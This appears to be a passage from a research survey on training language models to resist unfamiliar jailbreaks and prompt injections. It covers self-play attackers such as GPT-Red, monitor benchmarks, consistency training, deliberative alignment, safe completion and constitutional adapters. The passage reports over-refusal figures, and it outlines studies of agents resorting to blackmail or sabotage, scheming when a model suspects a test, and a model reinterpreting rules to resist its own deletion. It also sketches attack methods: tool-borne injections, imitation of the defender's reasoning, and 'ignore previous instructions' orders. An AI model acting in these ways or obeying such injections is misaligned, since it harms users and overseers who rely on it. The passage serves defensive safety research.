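*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends self-play to conversations of several turns, training both the attacker and the defender on them. The trained Qwen defender reduced attack success by 68.3% on AdvBench and 52.6% on WildJailbreak, neither of which was in its training distribution. However, these figures come from tests against the untrained attacker, and the trained one was stronger.

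### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker can easily come to rely on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. With self-play, where the defender trains too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without. As the defender learns to resist a tactic, the attacker stops earning reward for it and has to try something else.

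Still, 4.6 is small compared with the 5,700 tactics behind WildJailbreak. This count uses a list of only 35 much broader categories, but the attacker evidently used a small part of even that list.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety more directly. Its attacker loses reward if a new attack resembles earlier successful ones, and its attacks have to work against several models. The method also trains the judge to distinguish harmful answers, plain refusals, and safe, useful answers. After ten rounds, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in reasoning ability. The checks on general ability did not include a test of over-refusal.

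Developers also disagree about whether one model should be both attacker and defender. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on testing attackers against defenders, notes that some methods use separate models so that the two goals don't conflict within one set of weights. An attacker that keeps adapting to the latest defender may also forget tactics that used to work, and the defender may then lose its resistance to them. *DARWIN* (2026) avoids this by keeping the attacker's weights fixed and storing successful strategies in a growing list.

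### GPT-Red

The largest test of self-play so far is GPT-Red, an attack model that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in July 2026. They trained it from GPT-5.5 with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

GPT-Red mainly addresses prompt injection. In a typical exercise, the defender is working on a task, such as summarising emails or fixing code, and the attacker may change one piece of the material the defender reads. The attacker has a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and can test attacks on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender earns reward for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing its original task.

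Self-play suits training a model to protect a secret, because a program can often check whether the secret has leaked, which is easier than judging whether an answer about chemistry is harmful. A defender that refuses everything also fails its task, so the reward discourages over-refusal without a separate set of harmless prompts.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against each of three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed language model that could refine its attacks by trying them out, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and ended up the most robust. All three attackers wrote new prompts throughout training, so new prompts alone were evidently less useful than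 prompts from an attacker that was itself improving.

With only one defender, though, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to target each one's weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to tailor them.

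They found little sign of the forgetting that worries DARWIN's developers. On one type of task, later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did worse against defenders it had not trained against.

Wallace and colleagues report that the finished GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a 2025 public competition, while human competitors had succeeded in 13%. After practising on a simulation, it also got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents.

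### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 99.95% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Over 96% |
| Human attacks saved from the competition | 100% |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |

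The last row best shows how the model handles attacks that training did not cover. The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. The model clearly learned something that carried over to new situations, since its robustness on these tests rose during training to final levels between just over 50% and 89%.

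The gap between 99.95% and just over 50% shows that a model's result on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar ones. These figures don't estimate how often GPT-5.6 would fail in ordinary use, because some of the tests deliberately contain the hardest attacks and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that even in tests of the same product, attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than through the chat.

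The perfect score on saved human attacks comes from a fixed test, since people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for over-refusal with purpose-built tests, but its announcement gives no over-refusal rates. Robustness to one class of attack, in which injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

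There is much less evidence for harmful-request jailbreaks. GPT-Red trained on some of these, including multi-turn conversations, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images, and they plan to expand all three. The attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result therefore can't be credited to GPT-Red, especially as OpenAI had run a separate search for such jailbreaks.

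### Does more variety always help?

The gains from DAT and self-play suggest that safety training generalizes better when its data is more varied. A test of monitors, separate models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones, was less encouraging. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on a deliberately narrow set of safety data, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery and lying about tool use.

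The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. A monitor built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, but an average of only 38.8% across the seven new kinds. It caught 46.3% of jailbreaks and almost none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then added some of the missing failures to the training data. Two of the seven kinds involve deception about tools, so training on one helps with the other, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They instead compared two ways of using the same extra data. For each kind of failure, they trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They also trained one monitor on all six kinds together. If training on varied failures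 helps a monitor generalize, the single monitor should catch more than the six combined.

It did so for hidden tool use and for scheming, where the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. On most other kinds, the two approaches caught about the same share. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of variety "is not robust".

The comparison slightly favors the six separate monitors over the single one. Each of the six may wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, and allowing more false flags makes it easier to catch failures. The comparison may therefore understate the benefit of variety. Monitors also have a different task from a model that learns to refuse, so the result may not carry over exactly.

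Training examples can vary in their wording or in the kind of misbehaviour they cover. Hu and colleagues added new wordings of requests for the same 100 harmful behaviours, which helped against further wordings from the same generator. When Feng and colleagues added new kinds of misbehaviour, it only sometimes helped with yet another kind. A model trained on many disguised requests for a weapon has a good chance of handling another one, but may have learned little about agents that lie about failed function calls.

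Varying the training attacks sometimes seems to make very little difference. When Obidov and colleagues trained their AttentionSwitch add-on on a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and strings of tokens, the models rejected 96.58% of harmful prompts, almost the same as after training on plain requests alone. Training only on human-written jailbreaks did slightly better than the mixture, at 98.32%. These models already refused most of the attacks without the add-on, so variety may matter more for models that do not.

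Feng and colleagues suggest another way to deal with unforeseen failures, which is to have the monitor flag anything unlike its training data. The best version raised the average share of failures caught from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili because they were unfamiliar. For a similar detector, adding 20 harmless Swahili examples cut this from 98.4% to 7.6%. This correction needs few examples, but it again depends on someone noticing what the data lacks.

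### What self-play leaves fixed

Self-play does remove the fixed list of adversarial prompts. It does not remove every fixed choice behind them. Let S be the set of starting situations, such as plain requests or agent tasks, and A the set of attackers that training can produce. Ideal self-play would train the model to minimise

max E[L(a(s))], with *s* drawn from S

where the maximum is over the attackers *a* in A, and a(s) is the attack that *a* writes for situation *s*. In the terms that Hu and colleagues use, a better attacker reduces search errors within these limits. Coverage errors remain for situations outside S and for attacks that no attacker in A would write.

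Developers set these limits partly on purpose. Tan and colleagues start their attacker with 200 harmful requests and examples of nine ways to disguise them. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a set of ordinary files, so its usual exercises don't include attacks that need two separate web pages. In its jailbreak exercises, the software also rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This keeps the training realistic but presumably excludes the nonsense strings that automated searches produce.

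An attacker can still go beyond its examples. GPT-Red's early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions, but it later began imitating the defender's reasoning, a method new to its developers. GPT-5.6's results in agentic coding show that a defender's resistance can also extend to a domain where it had not trained against these attacks. This kind of training therefore covers a wider range of attacks than a fixed list of prompts does, and that range can grow as the attacker learns.

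However, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against earlier models and used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red's training was complete. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a very large and varied supply of attacks, but GPT-Red was no longer being trained to adapt its strategy as GPT-5.6 improved. OpenAI plans to address this between releases by training each new attacker against stronger models.

Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red's win over the human competitors does not mean it is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. OpenAI still uses human red teams alongside it.

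## Teaching reasons and consistency instead of more examples

Training on attacks, however varied, covers only those the attacker devises. Developers can also change what the model learns from each prompt. If the model learned that disguising a request doesn't change what is being asked, or learned the rule behind a refusal, a few examples might protect it against many disguises.

### Answering the disguised request like the plain one

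Many jailbreaks disguise a request that the model would refuse if someone asked plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's answer to the plain request as the lesson for the disguised one. The model first answers the plain request, *x*. The researchers then add a jailbreak to get a disguised version, *x′*, and fine-tune the model to give its earlier answer, *y*, to that version. If π₀ is the model before this training and π the model during it, training minimises

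−log π(y|x′), with *y* drawn from π₀(·|x)

The modified KL penalty that Su and colleagues tested relies on a similar idea.

A second version of consistency training penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the disguised prompt and those on the plain one, measured over the final tokens that the two prompts share.

The researchers built the training data from HarmBench requests, which they disguised with role play, added strings of text, or long lists of harmless requests. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused when plain but answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. They trained four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

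One reason to use the model's own answers is that stored answers go out of date. The developer's policy may change, or the answers may come from a weaker model. To measure the effect of using a weaker model's answers, Irpan and colleagues also trained the newer models on answers from the previous generation. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash answered four sets of prompts, the first two harmful and the last two harmless.

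| Extra training | ClearHarm jailbreaks | WildGuard jailbreaks | XSTest | Disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

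Training on consistent answers stopped most of the attacks, but the model's refusal rate on disguised harmless requests rose from 2% to 27%. The selection of examples probably explains much of this increase. Every example ended in a refusal, so the model could do well by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, as the models in the self-mined hardness experiments did. The same method could also teach the model to answer disguised harmless requests if the training included them, with the model's own helpful answers as targets. Irpan and colleagues left out data against over-refusal to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding it would help.

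Training on fresh answers was not clearly better than training on old ones. On Gemma 3 4B, training on the older model's answers cut ClearHarm attack success from 88.8% to 3.9%, while consistency training, which uses fresh answers, cut it only to 33.7%. But the older answers caused more refusals of disguised harmless requests on both Gemma 3 models, and fewer on Gemini. All three models also scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on a general knowledge test with the older answers.

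Training on consistent answers may teach a model to recognise a disguise and respond to it, rather than to ignore it. In a parallel experiment on sycophancy, where the "disguise" was a user's stated opinion, this training made Gemma 3 4B's answers more consistent but moved its activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart. If the model did learn to recognise the misleading cue, the training would be less useful against a cue it had never seen.

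Consistency training also depends on the model already responding well to the plain request. If it responds harmfully, training would teach it to do the same when the request is disguised, so the researchers filtered those cases out. People still have to choose the plain requests and the disguises. The researchers tested on a mix of jailbreaks seen and unseen in training and reported one score for both, so the 2.9% doesn't show how well the training works against a new family of attacks.

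### Training a model to consult written rules

Ordinary safety training gives a model examples of which requests to refuse and leaves it to work out the rules. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company argued that this makes poor use of the data and draws the line between harmful and harmless badly. Its alternative is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training has four steps:

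1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety prompts together with the relevant written policy, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A second model that can read the policy filters the results.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text, so the model learns to recall the policy and apply it.
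4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the policies, to improve the reasoning.

Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers to reward.

A rule about helping someone evade the police applies in any language or encoding, so a model that has learned the rule only needs to work out what the user is asking for. In an example from OpenAI, its o1 model received an encoded request. It decoded the text in its chain of thought, identified the request and the attempt to trick it, and refused. The ability to decode text had made GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it helped o1 to refuse.

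That is one chosen example, but o1 was also better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a standard test, and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. However, o1 was a more capable model and had time to reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" in its announcement but gives no figures.

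Researchers outside OpenAI had no published policies or data to work from. *STAR-1* (2025) provided written policies for eight categories of harm and a training set of about 1,000 examples. A later study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model. This is consistent with the differences Chang and colleagues found between separately pretrained models.

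### Grading the answer instead of the request

A refusal policy based on the user's intent can fail when the intent is unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two questions that asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

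Their alternative, safe completion, builds on deliberative alignment but changes the reward. One reward model scores how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, *s*, and another scores how helpful it is, *h*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Some invented scores show what the formula encourages:

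| Answer to a dangerous request | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer that breaks the policy slightly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a bare refusal over full instructions by only exp(1), or about 2.7. It would multiply the odds of the refusal with alternatives over full instructions by exp(6), or about 400. The reward therefore strongly discourages harmful answers only if the model can find a safe answer that is also useful. The reward can also be higher for a slight violation than for a bare refusal.

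This could extend safety to new prompts because the harmful details in an answer stay much the same however someone asks for them. A model that has learned to leave those details out doesn't need to recognize every disguised request, but it still has to generalize this behavior to unfamiliar prompts.

Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training: one was trained with safe completion and the other to refuse. They drew four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model's answers were safer when the intent was unclear, and about as safe when it was plainly benign or malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. People who compared answers about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe,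 against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

The new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are mostly minor. A reward that tolerates slight violations might produce such failures.

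Of the unsafe answers about biology from GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. Severity is useful to measure because a jailbreak that gets only vague advice does less damage. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the prompts came from ordinary traffic, where the wordings an attacker would look for may be rare. The study reports no test with an attacker who adapts to the model.

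### When the reasoning changes nothing

Deliberative alignment and safe completion both assume that a model's reasoning helps determine its answer. Kim and Kumar argue that in current open models the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response already decided. They gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to Olmo 3 7B, gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models, and scored the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. The reasoning was safe for most prompts, but when it was harmful, the answer usually was too.

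The reasoning may have only justified a refusal the model would have given anyway, but this result doesn't prove that. All the prompts were harmful, so recognising the danger and refusing was the right response, and reasoning that determined the answer would also have matched it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

Kim and Kumar want a model to consider a harmful reading of a prompt before it settles on a safe answer, in the hope that this makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmful prompts they therefore reward the two parts of the output for opposite things. If M is a moderation tool's harm score, from 0 to 1, then

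reward for the reasoning = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

reward for the answer = 1 − M(answer)

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for extremely harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for being helpful.

Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole output quickly made the answers safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them worse. When the researchers stopped updating the model on outputs with perfectly safe answers, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to go together. Training became stable only when each reward applied to its own part of the text.

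They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, SEAR-1.5B, in four separate runs and averaged the weights. They attacked it with an automated search for token strings and with PAIR, in which a language model refines its attack after each reply. They also measured how often it answered harmless prompts from three over-refusal tests, and combined the two rates into one score:

score = √((attacks resisted² + harmless prompts answered²) / 2)

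SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only for safe answers and 0.909 for an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion weights. But the formula measures a trade-off poorly because it favours lopsided results. A model that refuses everything gets 0.707, slightly more than one that resists 70% of attacks and answers 70% of harmless prompts. The separate rates are more informative, and Kim and Kumar report that SEAR-1.5B over-refused less than a wide range of other models.

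They also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. The table gives the average safety of the final answer, where 1 is safest.

| Training | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Summed rewards | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, for comparison | 0.610 | 0.677 |

SEAR-1.5B recovered best, though only slightly better than the model with summed rewards. Recovery helps against attacks on the reasoning, much as it did for the models that Qi and colleagues trained to overcome shallow safety alignment. But recovery doesn't show that the reasoning now matters more, because a model that ignored its reasoning and refused every harmful prompt would also pass this test.

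### Explaining why a rule exists

Rules don't cover situations that their writers didn't foresee. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. The spec still sets firm limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

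The update describes a goal more than a tested result. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A model trained on such examples could get them all right without learning which principle decides a close case.

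The clearest published test of teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, which trains its models on a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal through misconduct such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

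The researchers then generated new answers using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. Both sets used the same kind of scenario and showed the assistant behaving well, so the difference came from how the answers were written.

A dataset even less like the test worked better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to roughly 1%, about the same as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test achieved. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.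 Careful answers therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of explaining reasons from the effect of better answers in general.

These tests cover an agent's own misconduct, so they do not show that teaching reasons protects against users who want harmful answers. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak.

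The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes Model Spec Midtraining, in which a model reads documents explaining its intended behaviour before later training. Models generalised better from specifications that explained the values behind the rules than from lists of rules. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers studied only one form of misalignment and did not test new attacks or whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

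*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles it receives. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen set of principles, so the model can't memorise a single set. The tests use principles and subject areas absent from training, and measure how well the answers follow the principles and how often they violate them.

### Principles tested against jailbreaks

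In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) applied training on principles to jailbreaks. They first trained small add-ons on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but these generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks. They then had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, none of which contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult problem, and others were stories about an AI that behaves well.

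Training on any new text can change a model's style and weaken its refusals. To remove such side effects, the researchers made a second set of documents in almost the same way from a handbook on careful work, with no ethical content. They trained one add-on on each set and subtracted the second from the first:

new weights = W + α · (ΔW from the constitution − ΔW from the handbook)

W stands for the model's original weights, and α sets the strength of the defence, much as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

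The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The adapter helped against fixed attacks, including requests reworded in the past tense or disguised as code. Against two attackers that escalate over a conversation and adapt to the model's replies, it raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 30 percentage points. An adapter trained on the constitution alone, without the subtraction, raised it by about 15 points. The handbook adapter made the model easier to jailbreak, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

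The researchers also compared the adapters with safety instructions in a system prompt. The two worked about equally well on fixed attacks. But when thousands of words of unrelated text separated the instructions from the attack, the instructions made the model less safe than it was without them, while the adapters kept working.

At normal strength, the adapter raised refusals on two over-refusal tests by 10 to 18 points and made the model worse at coding and using tools, though its knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. Lowering α reduces over-refusal but also weakens the defence.

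The gains were smaller and less consistent in three other model families, none larger than 8 billion weights. Qwen3.5 had also gone through its own post-training on data that is not public, which may have included the attacks even though the adapter's training data did not. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks optimised against the adapter itself, because they designed it for models that a company runs on its own servers.

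### Which methods faced unfamiliar attacks

The table compares the methods that researchers tested on harmful requests. The row for deliberative alignment uses OpenAI's announcement.

| Method | Tested on attack families absent from its training | Adaptive attacker | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Partly, in one score with familiar attacks | No | Rose |
| Deliberative alignment | Yes, but without figures | None reported | Lower than GPT-4o's |
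| Safe completion | No separate test | None reported | Helpfulness scores instead |
| Competing rewards | No separate score | Yes | Lower than in rival models |
| Constitutional adapters | Yes | Yes, without access to the adapter | Rose by 10–18 points |

Constitutional adapters are the only method here with figures for all three, all from small models. In a similarly demanding test, the AttentionSwitch add-on caused less over-refusal, so principles are not the only way to protect a model against prompts outside its training set. A direct comparison would need the same starting model and the same attackers for both methods.

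The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their products on written principles, but the published comparisons do not isolate how much this helps against unfamiliar jailbreaks. OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6 evaluated training on GPT-Red's attacks, not training on principles. The missing evidence would be easier to get for consistency training, because Irpan and colleagues would only need to score familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks separately.
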